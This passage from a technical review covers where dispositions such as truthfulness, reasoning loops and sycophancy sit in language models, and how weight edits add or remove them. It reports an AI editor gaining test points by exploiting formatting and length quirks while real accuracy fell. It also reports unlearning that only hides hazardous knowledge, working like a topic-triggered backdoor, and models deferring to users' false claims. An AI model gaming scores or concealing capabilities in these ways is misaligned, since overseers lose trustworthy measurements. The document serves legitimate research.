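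Wang and Veitch compared the 16 chosen heads with 16 randomly drawn sets of 16 heads. With this simple steering, the chosen heads scored significantly higher, while steering the random heads often had no noticeable effect on truthfulness. Many researchers would have stopped there and concluded that truthfulness is located in the chosen heads.

But an average difference is only one possible edit, and it may be a poor one for some heads. Wang and Veitch therefore trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. They turned the questions into pairs of true and false answers and used IPO, a relative of DPO that pushes the log-odds of the better answer up by a fixed amount instead of rewarding ever larger shifts. In each layer, the trained edit adds

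(a · o) Σ W_h b_h

to the residual stream. Here o is the combined output of the layer's heads, W_h is the matrix through which head h writes to the stream, and a and b_h are trained vectors. This is a rank-one change. To confine the edit to certain heads, they set b_h to zero for all the others.

Trained edits at the 16 chosen heads worked about as well as the same kind of edit with all 1,024 heads available. But trained edits at the random heads often worked just as well, even though those same heads had looked useless under simple steering. This weakens the evidence that the disposition is located in the chosen heads.

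Editing sixteen heads might allow too much freedom, so Wang and Veitch also edited 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time. Five of these edits worked as well as the edit that could use every head, although none of the five heads had an accurate probe. If that proportion held across the model, about 210 heads would each be enough on their own, but a sample of 24 leaves a wide margin of error.

### Why this defeats the inference

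A successful edit is evidence that a head holds truthfulness only if edits succeed more often at heads that hold it than at heads that don't:

odds after = odds before × P(success | holds it) / P(success | does not)

In the most favourable case, exactly one head holds truthfulness and an edit there always works. Edits worked at 5 of 24 random heads, so success is about 4.8 times (1/0.21) as likely at the right head as at a random one. A successful edit therefore raises the probability that a given head is the right one from about 0.1% to about 0.5%. For sets of 16 heads, random choices often did as well as the chosen ones, so this ratio is close to 1 and success is almost no evidence of location.

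The edit works at so many different heads because whatever a head writes to the residual stream reaches all later layers. Training only has to find a vector that the head can write and that makes later layers favour true answers. It can therefore make a head cause truthful answers even if that head had no role in them before. A single-head edit is also less local than it sounds, because only b_h in the formula is confined to the head, while a can depend on the output of all 32 heads in the layer.

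One defence of the original 16 heads is that they responded better to simple steering, which uses only differences already present in the model. That comparison is partly circular because the same activity determines both how accurate a head's probe is and how good its steering vector is, so a head with a poor probe also tends to give a noisy vector.

The chosen heads also kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice scores, which compare the probabilities of prewritten answers. Wang and Veitch suggest that these heads may be special for what the model "knows" rather than what it writes. A model can give a true answer more probability than a false one and still write neither, because both are improbable. So even if they are right, the heads would not be a good place to monitor truthfulness, since changes elsewhere can alter what the model writes.

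Showing that the heads are necessary would better support the claim about location. If switching them off made Alpaca less truthful than switching off random heads did, that evidence would not depend on what training can install. The editing experiments do not test this.

### An edit that stops reasoning loops

A different kind of edit raised the same question in November 2026. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra to make the small model Qwen3.5-0.8B better at mathematics without using gradients. Before the edit, Qwen repeated the same reasoning until it ran out of tokens in 93% of its answers to the 500 problems in MATH-500. After Astra changed 0.016% of the weights, accuracy rose from 7.9% to 48.1%, and the score on an instruction-following test tripled.

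Astra did this partly by experiment. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading*, points out that it wrote Python programs and ran the network, unlike in some of the other demonstrations, where it only read printed weights. It had 50 batches of runs on practice problems, and its instructions mentioned looping as a possible fault. It compared Qwen's activity on short texts with and without repetition to find a direction u in the residual stream. Then it changed the output vectors of 64 neurons in each of layers 15 and 19:

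W′ = W − 6 u uᵀ W

Here W contains the output vectors of the 64 neurons, and u has length 1. If these neurons together write +1 along u, the edited neurons write 1 − 6 = −5. A coefficient of 1 instead of 6 would delete their contribution along u. Astra's edit reverses the signal and makes it five times as strong. Its success therefore shows that a strong push against u stops the loops, but the neurons' original output along u might or might not have caused the loops.

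*A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes the edit as activation steering that happens to be stored in weights, because the edit can only add a multiple of u.

### The same fix in other places

In *Exploring Weight-Space Programming* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), Astra searched three more times for an edit to improve the same model's mathematics. All three edits it found changed the MLP output matrix of layer 23, the last layer. One changed 1,023 weights and gained 29.45 points, another changed about a million and gained 5.00, and the third changed nearly two million and gained 27.30. If the loops were located in layers 15 and 19, these other successful edits should mostly have been there too.

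Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, gave the task to another editor, Claude Opus 5.5, which made its changes even later in the network. It altered the final rescaling step and the scores of two output tokens, "Wait" and the marker that ends the thinking. The rescaling change acts like a higher sampling temperature, which makes the model's choices more random. That change alone produced about a third of the gain in mathematics, without changing anything that looks like a mechanism for loops.

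Gradient training produced a fix at the other end of the network. Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, had Qwen answer practice problems with thinking switched off, rewrote its correct answers as short pieces of reasoning, and trained the model on these, updating only the weights with the largest gradients. One such edit changed 1,398 weights, 64% of them in four columns of matrices in layers 0 to 2.

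These columns seem to have been convenient places to edit, with no special connection to loops. Each one multiplies a channel whose activity hardly varies from token to token. One channel has a mean of 2.24 and a standard deviation of 0.18, so changing its column by a vector Δ adds roughly 2.24Δ to the stream at every token. Bias terms would normally supply such a constant, but Qwen's linear layers have none, so training used the steadiest channels instead. When Syed trained only these four columns, the edited model solved 42.7% of 96 problems, compared with 11.5% for the unedited model. Replacing the edit with three fixed vectors added to the unedited model gave 45.8%.

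Yang, Wang and Bai (2026), in *Steering Out of the Loop*, stopped the loops without changing the weights. They switched off Qwen's thinking mode and recovered 93% of the gain they measured for Astra's edit, so the edit had mostly let the model use an ability it already had.

| Fix | Where it acts | MATH-500 before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, Takehi and colleagues | Layers 15 and 19 | 7.9% | 48.1% |
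| Astra, best search by Hu and colleagues | Layer 23 | 8.4% | 37.8% |
| Claude, best run by Kundu | Final rescaling and output scores | 6.7% | 58.1% |
| Gradient training, 1,398 weights, Syed | Mostly layers 0 to 2 | 7.9% | 47.1% |
| Thinking switched off, Yang and colleagues | No weights | 7.6% | 48.6% |

The evaluations differ slightly, so small gaps between the rows mean little. But anyone who saw only one row could have given a plausible account of where Qwen's loops are located.

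Most of the fixes add something instead of removing a step that the loop depends on. Their success at several sites is therefore not good evidence that all those sites are genuine links in a chain, where breaking any link stops the loop. Astra's edit pushes hard against u, and Syed's adds a nearly constant vector. Syed also measured how closely the residual stream pointed along u on recorded loops. At layer 15, Astra's edit lowered the cosine from 0.214 to 0.065, while Syed's left it at 0.206. An edit can therefore stop most loops while activity along u stays strong.

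Methods for finding the right layer without editing it also disagree. In *Tree-Ising* (Salloum and Ali, 2026), a scan for MLPs that write more along a loop direction during loops ranked layers 23, 19 and 15 highest. A gradient-based estimate of which layers keep a loop going ranked layers 14, 21, 18 and 16 highest. Salloum and Ali excluded layer 23 after seeing the scores, so the scan's agreement with Astra's choice is weaker evidence than it looks.

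They then solved for a different set of changes in layers 15 and 19, using only sign flips and multiplication by powers of two. This edit changed 112,630 weights and reached 54.6%, against 51.7% for Astra's edit in the same evaluation. Without those restrictions, a rank-one solution to the same problem changed 7 million weights and did about equally well on practice questions, so the number of changed weights is again a poor guide to how local a change is.

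### What the edits could not change

Stopping the loops helped so much because the loops had hidden an ability the model already had. Kundu found that no edit helped Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops. *Edits Without Abilities* (Hennara, Hreden and colleagues, 2026) looked for the limits of the approach by having Claude Opus 5.5 edit Qwen3.5-0.8B for six image-reading tasks, including handwriting, scanned pages, tables and visual mathematics.

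The edits mostly changed how the model wrote. On English handwriting, the word error rate fell from 0.35 to 0.20, while the character error rate fell only from 0.08 to 0.07. Claude had noticed that the reference transcriptions had a space before punctuation marks, and its edit added those spaces. On Arabic handwriting, which the model reads badly, Claude calculated that even a perfect boost to the model's top choice would raise the probability of the correct token only from 0.269 to 0.30.

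Claude could also improve a score by changing the wrong disposition. Most replies to the visual mathematics questions were too long for the 256-token limit, so Claude made the model more concise. Accuracy on the private test questions fell from 24.8% to 17.1% with the larger search budget, because the edit discouraged the reasoning needed for harder questions.

Most of the final edits were in the last MLP layer, where Claude could calculate their exact effect on the next token. An edit's location may therefore reflect what the editor can compute, just as the location of Syed's edit reflected which channels were steady. Even so, the calculation did not capture later consequences. In five of the six tasks, suppressing a wrong token made the next wrong alternative more likely.

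### Tests that would support a location

None of this matters much to someone who only wants to change the behaviour and can use whichever edit works. A claim about location needs more support, starting with a comparison between the chosen site and random sites. The comparison has to give both the same freedom: if the experimenter trains an edit at the chosen site, the edits at random sites need training too. It should also cover several sizes of edit. Syed allowed 4,096 tokens per answer and trained the same number of weights at chosen and random positions:

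| Weights trained | Chosen by gradient | Random |
|---|---|---|
| 1,398 | 42.9% | 16.3% |
| 139,750 | 45.5% | 43.4% |

The unedited model scored 15.4%. The choice of which weights to edit mattered a great deal at the smaller edit size but hardly at all at the larger one, which is close to the size of Astra's edit. This result doesn't show that Astra's own method would have worked on random weights, because gradient training set the values here.

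Even that result does not show that the chosen weights cause the loops, since a site can pass this test by being easy to edit. The four steady columns also beat four random columns from the same matrices, by about 45% to 20%, apparently because they are a good place to add a constant. The experimenter also needs to check whether the original behaviour depends on the site.

A test of necessity removes the site's contribution and adds nothing designed to produce the desired result. For a disposition that comes from fine-tuning, the experimenter can restore the base model's weights or its activity at that site, as in the cache swaps and in Haseeb and Tahir's test of attention heads. Such a test gives better evidence of location than a trained edit does. For Astra's edit, a coefficient of 1 would be more informative than 6, because it would remove the neurons' contribution along u without reversing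 it.

A negative result is harder to interpret, because other components may compensate or the behaviour may depend on a threshold. Syed's edit is a small example. Qwen finished about 60 of 500 answers with only the edited weights in the four columns, about 65 with only the remaining edited weights, and about 340 with both. Either part would therefore seem almost irrelevant if tested alone, but responsible for nearly the whole effect if removed.

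The edit should also be specific. Hase and colleagues checked whether rewriting one fact disturbed similar facts, and edits to dispositions need an equivalent check. A model edited to stop endorsing users' mistakes should still be able to agree when the user is right and accept a valid correction. Making every answer more random, as Claude's rescaling did, can reduce a bad habit without changing anything specific to that habit.

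Finally, the edit should work beyond the data used to find it. Syed trained on one set of mathematics problems, and the 139,750-weight edit raised accuracy on another from 13.6% to 56.1%. But on programming problems, it reduced the number of answers that finished thinking from 61 of 164 to 36, while Astra's edit raised it to 105. Looping on code may depend on different parts of the model, or Syed's constant push may suit only mathematical reasoning. Either way, success on mathematics alone would not have shown where looping in general is located. Likewise, an edit at a proposed location for sycophancy should work on subjects and kinds of user pressure that weren't used to find it.

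## Adding and removing dispositions after training

Researchers can often change a behaviour without knowing where in the weights it is located, because quite different edits can have the same effect on it. These edits range from shifting every weight in a model to setting a thousand weights to zero, and they have different side effects. Most of them have been tried on sycophancy, so these side effects can be compared.

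### Adding and subtracting a weight difference

The bluntest method uses the whole weight difference, which Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Editing models with task arithmetic*, called a task vector:

τ = θ(fine-tuned) − θ(base)

Here θ is the list of all the weights in a model. Adding τ to a model should strengthen what the fine-tuning taught, and subtracting it should weaken it:

θ(new) = θ + ατ  or  θ(new) = θ − ατ

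To make a model less sycophantic, an editor first trains a copy to be more sycophantic. The editor then computes τ, the copy's weights minus the original's, and subtracts ατ from the original weights. The number α sets the strength of the edit.

Subtracting τ from the sycophantic copy, with α = 1, would only restore the original model. Subtracting it from the original model works only if moving the weights the opposite way also changes the behaviour the opposite way, and this can fail with as few as two weights. Suppose two successive layers multiply an agreement signal by w₁ and then by w₂, so its final strength is w₁w₂. Both weights are 1 in the original model and 1.5 after fine-tuning, so τ = (0.5, 0.5).

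| Model | Weights | Signal |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | (1.5, 1.5) | 2.25 |
| Base | (1, 1) | 1 |
| Base − τ | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 |
| Base − 2τ | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Base − 3τ | (−0.5, −0.5) | 0.25 |

Adding τ raises the signal by 1.25, but subtracting it lowers the signal by only 0.75, and subtracting too much brings the signal back. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) warns more generally that interactions between components can produce effects that simple linear models do not predict.

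Editors therefore choose α by trial. *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile* (2026) subtracts skills from robot-control models. It uses the smallest α that reduces success at the unwanted skill to zero, and breaks ties by success at other skills. This rule works better for a skill that should be removed entirely than for sycophancy, which can also be too low.

A task vector also contains whatever else the fine-tuning taught. *Personality Vector* (2025) subtracted weight differences for personality traits from a base model. The model's scores on a personality questionnaire moved in the opposite direction, as hoped, but its answers began to include disclaimers such as "As an AI, I do not have feelings". The vectors for different traits overlapped, apparently because each contained general habits of conversation and emotional expression, so subtracting any of them made the model worse at natural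 dialogue.

One remedy is to subtract only the part of a task vector that other task vectors don't share. *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) does this for toxicity. The more vectors it compared with the toxicity vector, the less accuracy the model lost on unrelated tasks. Contrastive weight steering, which Fierro and Roger introduced in 2025, instead trains one copy of the model to show the trait and another to show its opposite, then uses the difference between their weights. Whatever both copies learned, such as the topic and format of the examples, largely cancels out.

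### How well subtraction works on sycophancy

*Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control* (Perin, Boscaini and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A judge model scored how strongly the answers showed one of three traits: sycophancy, "evil" or hallucination. To test addition, the researchers edited an ordinary model and measured how much the trait increased. To test subtraction, they used a system prompt to bring out the trait and measured how much remained after the edit. The table gives the sycophancy scores.

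| Method | Llama, adding | Llama, subtracting | Qwen, adding | Qwen, subtracting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 3.6 | 92.1 | 4.4 | 64.7 |
| Steering vector | 63.9 | 53.7 | 90.5 | 10.9 |
| Task vector | 89.6 | 32.3 | 60.1 | 10.5 |
| Contrastive weight steering | 87.1 | 24.9 | 91.0 | 5.8 |
| Steer2Edit | 81.4 | 5.3 | 50.4 | 3.7 |
| Training-free task vector | 94.6 | 14.6 | 89.8 | 3.1 |

Task vectors worked, but they left about a third of the prompted sycophancy in Llama. (The last two rows are rank-one edits, which need no fine-tuned copy.)

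Side effects depended heavily on the trait. Subtracting a sycophancy task vector lowered Llama's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 1.3 points and barely lowered its score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. But adding an "evil" task vector lowered its GSM8K accuracy from 77.1% to 60.0%, and subtracting hallucination by contrastive weight steering lowered it to 0.3%. Perin and colleagues reversed the settings that had worked best for addition instead of tuning the strength of the subtractions separately, so a weaker subtraction might have avoided the drop to 0.3%.

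Combining edits caused further problems. Subtracting the hallucination vector alone reduced Llama's hallucination score from 97.5 to 26.0, but subtracting all three task vectors together reduced it only to 44.7, and mathematics accuracy fell to 32.9%. The other two vectors partly cancelled the effect of the first, so the effects of weight differences do not simply add up.

The low sycophancy scores in the table also need some care, because the subtracted sycophancy came from a system prompt, not training. An edit could therefore lower the scores by making the model less responsive to that kind of prompt. The Qwen results show some sign of this. A training-free edit against hallucination lowered the "evil" score from 69.9 to 0.02, slightly further than the edit designed to reduce "evil", and also lowered sycophancy from 64.7 to 6.6. In Llama the edits were more specific, though the one against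 hallucination still cut sycophancy nearly in half.

The effects were also much smaller on other tests of sycophancy, in which users state an opinion. The same kind of edit that took Llama from 92.1 to 14.6 in the table reduced agreement with users' opinions from 95.3% to 92.1% on language research, from 91.2% to 88.2% on philosophy and from 83.5% to 75.3% on politics.

### Rank-one edits to single components

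Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, turn a steering vector into many small weight changes. They sort a model's responses by whether they show the target behaviour and average the output of each attention and MLP block over each group. The difference between the two averages is the steering vector s for that block. Every attention head and neuron in the block then gets its own rank-one change:

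ΔW = λ u kᵀ

The output direction u is s scaled to length 1, so the edit changes only the component's output along s.

The input direction k determines which inputs trigger the edit. A component with weights W and input h already writes s · Wh = (Wᵀs) · h along s. Sun and colleagues therefore set k to Wᵀs, also scaled to length 1, so the edit is strongest on the inputs where the component already contributed most to the behaviour or suppressed it most. For a neuron, h is a single number, its activation, so k is +1 or −1 and the edit adds a multiple of s to the neuron's output vector.

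The strength λ depends on how closely the component's typical output points along s. With μ as the component's average input, they compute

g = cos(s, Wμ)
λ = sign(g) · max(|g| − c, 0) / d

where c is a threshold below which a component gets no edit, and d controls the overall size. If c and d are both 0.1, a head with g = 0.4 gets λ = 3, a head with g = −0.15 gets −0.5, and a head with g = 0.08 stays as it was. The first head's contribution to the behaviour grows, while the second head's opposition to it shrinks, so both edits move the model toward the behaviour. Reversing every λ moves it away.

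Sun and colleagues used the method to make models refuse harmful requests under jailbreak attacks, prefer truthful answers, and reason more briefly. When the two performed equally well on unrelated tasks, it beat the strongest ordinary steering method by 17.2% on refusal, 9.8% on truthfulness and 12.2% on shorter reasoning. The best edits for refusal and truthfulness were mostly in a few attention heads, while those for shorter reasoning covered many neurons across many layers.

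They think this confirms that different types of component encode these behaviours, but the evidence is weaker than that. The threshold c removes small edits by design, so some of the sparsity comes from the method. And g measures whether a component's output points along s, which can happen even if the behaviour doesn't depend on that component. Truthfulness is also the disposition that Wang and Veitch improved by training edits at random heads.

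Perin and colleagues found larger side effects than Sun and colleagues. When they used Steer2Edit to add traits to Llama, MMLU accuracy fell by 4.3 to 4.9 points. Subtracting hallucination from Qwen lowered MMLU accuracy from 71.8% to 24.1%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, although here too they just reversed the sign of the strength chosen for addition.

Their own method, the training-free task vector, keeps the same output direction but chooses the input direction differently. It splits W into singular directions vᵢ with strengths σᵢ and sets

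k = Σ sign(μ · vᵢ) σᵢ vᵢ.

The signs make every term respond positively to the average input. If a matrix has strengths 3 and 1, and the average input has components 2 and −1 along the two directions, then k is (3, −1) and its response to the average input is 6 + 1 = 7. Without the signs it would be 5. The change has the same Frobenius norm as W, so one coefficient produces a proportionate edit in every layer. In their tests, this edit caused less damage for a given increase in the trait than adding the steering vector at the same place while the model runs.

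An edit that responds to the average input acts much like a constant push, which may be too simple for sycophancy. Zhu and Khalili (2026), in *WAQS*, get a push that varies with the activity x by training a curved probe,

f(x) = xᵀQx + q · x + b,

and moving x in the direction in which f changes fastest, 2Qx + q. This is a matrix times x plus a constant vector, so they can build it into the layer that produced x by replacing W with (I + 2αQ)W and adding the constant αq. They prove that no smooth probe more complicated than a quadratic allows this. Across tests of truthfulness, refusal and sycophancy, the varying push matched or improved on a constant one. GPT-6 Astra's edit against reasoning loops, (I − 6uuᵀ)W, is a special case without the constant.

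### Tuning a few heads

Training can also be limited to the components that seem to matter. *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2024) studied chat models that gave way when a user objected, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Llama-2-13B Chat wrongly admitted a mistake on 99.92% of questions and changed a correct answer to a wrong one on 81.11%.

To find the attention heads involved in apologising, the researchers compared a user's objection with a nearly identical message in which the user agreed ("I do think that is true"). They copied one head's output at a time from the agreeing run into the objecting run and measured how far the model's preference moved from "Apologies" toward "Yes, I'm sure". Only about 4% of heads had a noticeable effect. As the researchers replaced the outputs of more and more of these heads with their averages from the agreeing prompts,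 the share of responses that apologised fell from 100% to 18%, which is evidence that the behaviour relied on these heads.

Pinpoint tuning trains only the matrices of the selected attention heads and freezes the rest of the model. It reduced sycophancy at least as much as supervised fine-tuning of the whole model did. It also had little effect on general abilities such as arithmetic and coding, which full fine-tuning weakened.

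But the search picks out heads that respond to whether the user agrees or disagrees, and a model also needs that information when the user's objection is right. Counting apologies doesn't show whether the tuned model has become more discerning or just more stubborn, because a model that never apologises would score perfectly on questions it had answered correctly.

### Pruning a thousand weights

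Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested for this directly in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* They propose that a model gives way to a user's false claim as part of a broader process of revising its answer based on whatever the prompt contains.

Behaviour in frontier models fits this. Claude Opus 5 adopted an answer suggested by the user 21% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When the same suggestion came from a more credible source, such as a textbook or an expert, the rates rose to 27% and 98%. Half of these suggestions were correct, so Opus 5, though apparently less prone to flattery, was also reluctant to accept good corrections. Telling models that only a private grader would see their answer barely changed how much a user's false claim shifted their answers, so trying to please the user does not seem to explain much of the effect.

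To find out whether the two behaviours share weights, they collected 512 examples in which an open model gave way to a user, and another 512 of ordinary question answering and instruction following. For each weight w, they estimated how much setting it to zero would raise the loss ℓ on a sycophantic response:

score = −w · ∂ℓ/∂w

A weight of 0.02 with a gradient of −5 scores 0.1, so setting it to zero should make the response slightly less likely. They excluded the weights that mattered most for the ordinary examples, ranked the rest within each matrix, and zeroed the 1,000 highest-ranked weights in the whole model, about one in ten million.

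The share of answers that changed under pressure from a user fell from 57.4% to 37.5% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 51.3% to 29.4% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Zeroing 1,000 random weights of similar size in the same matrices made almost no difference. The reduction also held for new wordings, questions and kinds of pressure. When users gave a reason for their wrong answer, for example, Llama's rate fell from 89.7% to 55.4%. Neither model's score fell by more than 4 points on any of the 12 general benchmarks.

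With a system prompt to reflect before deferring, Llama did better on the basic test, at 21.8%, but its MMLU accuracy dropped from 57.0% to 35.9%, and it still deferred 79.2% of the time when the user gave a reason. By ordinary standards, then, pruning seems to cleanly remove part of the disposition.

The damage appeared only when the researchers tested whether the pruned models could still accept corrections. The table shows how far a claim moved the log-odds toward the answer it supported, before and after pruning.

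| Claim in the prompt | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, from the user | 5.91 → 2.95 | 19.06 → 13.29 |
| Incorrect, from the user | 5.59 → 3.63 | 16.37 → 9.42 |
| Correct, from a reliable source | 6.14 → 2.86 | 24.86 → 18.72 |
| Incorrect, from a reliable source | 6.49 → 3.88 | 24.97 → 15.91 |

In Llama, pruning reduced useful updating more than it reduced sycophancy. The effect of users' incorrect claims fell by 35%, while the effect of their correct claims fell by 50% and that of correct claims from reliable sources by 53%. The results were better in Qwen, where the effect of users' incorrect claims fell by 42% and that of correct claims from reliable sources by 25%. Both models could still learn the meaning of made-up labels from examples in the prompt, so they had not lost the general ability to use context.

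Shapira and colleagues then repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources, with no user opinions. About a third of the 1,000 weights were the same as before. Chance would produce almost no overlap with so many weights to choose from, and repeating the original selection on new examples of sycophancy produced an overlap of 70% to 85%. Caving in and being open to correction therefore depend partly on the same weights, even though people regard them as opposites.

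### Why the overlap makes clean removal hard

Suppose a user's bare assertion raises the log-odds of a suggested answer over the model's own by 5.6, and a reliable source raises them by 6.5. The model switches when the increase exceeds its own answer's lead, so either the user or the source can change an answer that leads by 5.

If an edit weakens the shared mechanism by 40%, the user's push falls to about 3.4 and the source's to about 3.9, so neither can change the answer to this question. This helps if the user was wrong but hurts if the source's correction was valid. Before the edit, the model followed the source but resisted the user when its original answer led by between 5.6 and 6.5. After the edit, it does so only when the lead is between 3.4 and 3.9, a narrower range. Weakening the shared mechanism therefore makes the model harder to persuade but no better at judging whom to believe.

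A cleaner edit would have to better separate sycophancy from accepting warranted corrections. Including warranted corrections among the ordinary examples might help, because the selection would then avoid weights that support them. There is some room for this, since two-thirds of the selected weights were outside the top 1,000 for reliable sources. But those weights could still affect how the model responds to reliable sources, so they may not be specific to sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues expect that separating the behaviours will probably require targeted training.

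"Sycophancy" also covers more than one behaviour. Pruning the weights had no consistent effect on flattering feedback or on excessive validation of users' personal views. On average, the share of overly positive feedback stayed at about 49% to 50% in Llama and rose from 42% to 48% in Qwen. An edit that removed all factual deference might therefore leave a model that still gives overly positive feedback on, for example, a bad poem.

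### Adding useful habits to small models

A trait that a model can already act out is fairly easy to add. Every method Perin and colleagues tested made Llama much more sycophantic. Habits such as checking its own work are a harder case, because they are useful only if the model is also able to do the checking.

Sadasivan (2026), in *Disposition Distillation at Small Scale*, tried to train models of 0.6 to 2.3 billion parameters to check their own work, admit uncertainty and use feedback. Larger models wrote the 1,085 examples used to train the first model, Qwen3-0.6B. In early results, accuracy on the programming test HumanEval rose from 14.6% to 29.9%, and the score a judge model gave for awareness of uncertainty rose by 33.9 points.

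Both gains disappeared when Sadasivan checked them. The programming test had cut off answers at 512 tokens. With a limit of 1,024, the original model scored 36.0% and the trained one 28.0%. Sadasivan blames long reasoning in the trained model's answers, but judging by these scores, the short limit seems to have mainly lowered the original model's score. The gain in awareness came from differences in how the judge was prompted. Under identical conditions, the trained model scored 12.07 out of 25 and the original 12.39.

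The model had learned a style. It wrote phrases such as "let me reconsider", but when told that its first answer was wrong, it recovered only 7.5% of the time, compared with 10.5% before training. Larger models also got worse. Qwen3-1.7B fell from 83.5% to 67.7% on a later programming evaluation, after training on data in which 89% of the teachers' responses were essays instead of code. Gemma 4 E2B learned from answers about French cooking that contained the correct facts, yet its own answers then covered only 37.9% of the required facts, down from 45.2%.

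Sadasivan then tried to change the dispositions without training, by turning down the attention heads most associated with them. None of five attempts worked cleanly, and the one that seemed promising failed when repeated with another random seed. A probe for whether the model's answer was correct scored 0.683 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) on data like its training examples, but only 0.516 on fresh prompts.

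Despite these failures, fine-tuning can add dispositions, and it has given other models sycophancy and self-doubt. But a model needs no new ability to agree or express doubt, whereas finding its own mistakes takes skill that the smallest models may lack. The uniform style of the training data may have mattered just as much, since learning that style was the easiest way to reduce the loss. Larger models trained on more varied examples could do better.

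### Whether the disposition is gone

Even an edit that works well might only suppress a disposition. The clearest evidence for this comes from unlearning, which is training meant to remove hazardous knowledge. Shone and Dunlap examined public models trained to forget cybersecurity material and concluded that most of the methods seemed to hide the knowledge. According to a news report, 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), some of the models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing when they had to choose a letter from A to D. But when the researchers compared the probabilities of the written-out answers, 14 of 23 models still ranked the right one first on most questions they had been able to answer before unlearning.

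The methods that generalised best seemed to work like a backdoor, with text about the forbidden subject acting as the trigger. A model trained this way can pass the usual test because the test contains the trigger. Blocking dangerous answers is still useful, but the low score on the test overstates what the model has lost.

Edits to single facts can be similarly shallow. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) calls an edit superficial if the model gives the new answer to the plain question but returns to the old one in certain contexts, such as after text that mentions the old answer. The paper measures how often the model's prediction matches the old answer and how often the old answer is more probable than the new one. The second measure can detect a partial return to the old answer even when it doesn't appear in the model's responses.

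Relearning tests are harder to interpret for dispositions than for knowledge. If a model recovers a fact that no one supplied, it must have stored that fact all along. But a disposition may require very little new information, so a model could pick up sycophancy again from a few examples even if an edit had removed it completely. Relearning speed is therefore informative only when compared with that of a similar model that never had the disposition. If the edited model learns it much faster, some of the disposition probably remained.

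Much of the evidence on whether edits to dispositions last comes from varying the prompt. The pruned models resisted kinds of pressure that had not been used to choose the weights, and Steer2Edit increased refusals under jailbreak attacks. These tests are useful, but they do not change the edited weights, whereas ordinary later training would. Suppression has been less secure where researchers have looked inside a model or trained it again. For example, toxic neurons survived DPO in GPT-2, and misalignment could return in Rao and colleagues' realigned model.

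Completely removing sycophancy may not be the right goal. If sycophancy depends on the process by which a model accepts corrections, much of that process has to stay, and later training could again make the model give too much weight to the user. Developers would then need to measure that weight after each round of training, because one successful edit might not last.

The table compares the methods. The scores for the first four are for prompted sycophancy in Llama, which was 92 before any edit.

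| Method | What changes | What it needs | Measured effect | Side effects | Evidence on durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task vector | All weights that fine-tuning moved | A copy trained to show the trait | Score falls to 32 | Can weaken natural dialogue; mathematics suffered badly when three were combined | Partly withstands a prompt for the trait |
| Contrastive weight steering | All weights on which two copies differ | Copies trained in opposite directions | Score falls to 25 | Small for sycophancy; mathematics collapsed for hallucination | Mostly withstands a prompt for the trait |
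| Steer2Edit | Selected heads and neurons, one direction each | Responses sorted by behaviour | Score falls to 5 | General knowledge falls by 6 points | More refusals under jailbreak attacks |
| Training-free task vector | Attention output matrices, one direction each | Contrasting prompts and average inputs | Score falls to 15 | Very small for sycophancy | Effect of only 3 to 8 points on other sycophancy tests |
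| Full fine-tuning | Potentially every weight | Corrective examples | Reduces sycophancy | Loses some arithmetic and coding ability | Repaired misalignment returned after more training |
| Pinpoint tuning | A small share of attention heads | A search for heads, then corrective examples | As good as full fine-tuning or better | Little loss of general ability | Carries over to other question sets |
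| Pruning | 1,000 weights | Gradients on sycophantic and ordinary examples | Llama changes its answer 38% of the time instead of 57% | Correct claims have about half as much influence in Llama | Holds for new wordings and kinds of pressure, but not for flattery |
| Training small models to check themselves | Low-rank additions to the weights | Examples written by larger models | No gain after re-testing | Lower accuracy on programming and cooking questions | No gain to preserve |

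## Controlling during training where a disposition forms

Removing a disposition from a finished model is hard partly because ordinary training doesn't separate it from everything else the model learns. Developers who control the training can instead reserve certain weights for the unwanted behaviour and delete those weights afterwards, or train in a way that puts little pressure on the model to learn it.

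### Reserving weights for one kind of example

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced a way to reserve weights. Ordinary training lets every example update every weight. Gradient routing applies a mask m that depends on the example. For a component with output a, the program replaces a with

m · a + (1 − m) · stop(a),

where stop(a) has the same value as a but passes no gradient back. The sum always equals a, so the mask doesn't affect what the model computes. But it multiplies the gradient flowing back through the component by m, so an example with m = 0 cannot train the component through that output.

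Cloud and colleagues remove a topic by training a model from scratch, directing the updates from that topic to chosen neurons, and deleting those neurons at the end. In their largest test, on a model of 0.7 billion weights, they reserved 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers for 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine". Deleting the neurons did general damage at first, raising the loss (the average prediction error) by 1.69 on text about hazardous biology and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. They then repaired the model with 32 training steps on ordinary text and tried to restore its knowledge of biology by retraining on two examples. Most of the damage that remained was specific to the topic, with the loss still 0.18 above its original level on hazardous biology and 0.03 above it on ordinary text.

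The loss on hazardous biology stayed almost as high (0.17) when Cloud and colleagues left the 20 routed tokens out of the calculation, so the reserved neurons had also picked up related material. They call this absorption. Once labelled examples have formed a useful feature in the reserved neurons, that feature also helps predict related unlabelled text, which leaves less error for the other weights to learn from.

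Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a successor, selective gradient masking. It sorts the training text into three groups:

| Text | Reserved weights during prediction | Weights the text may update |
|---|---|---|
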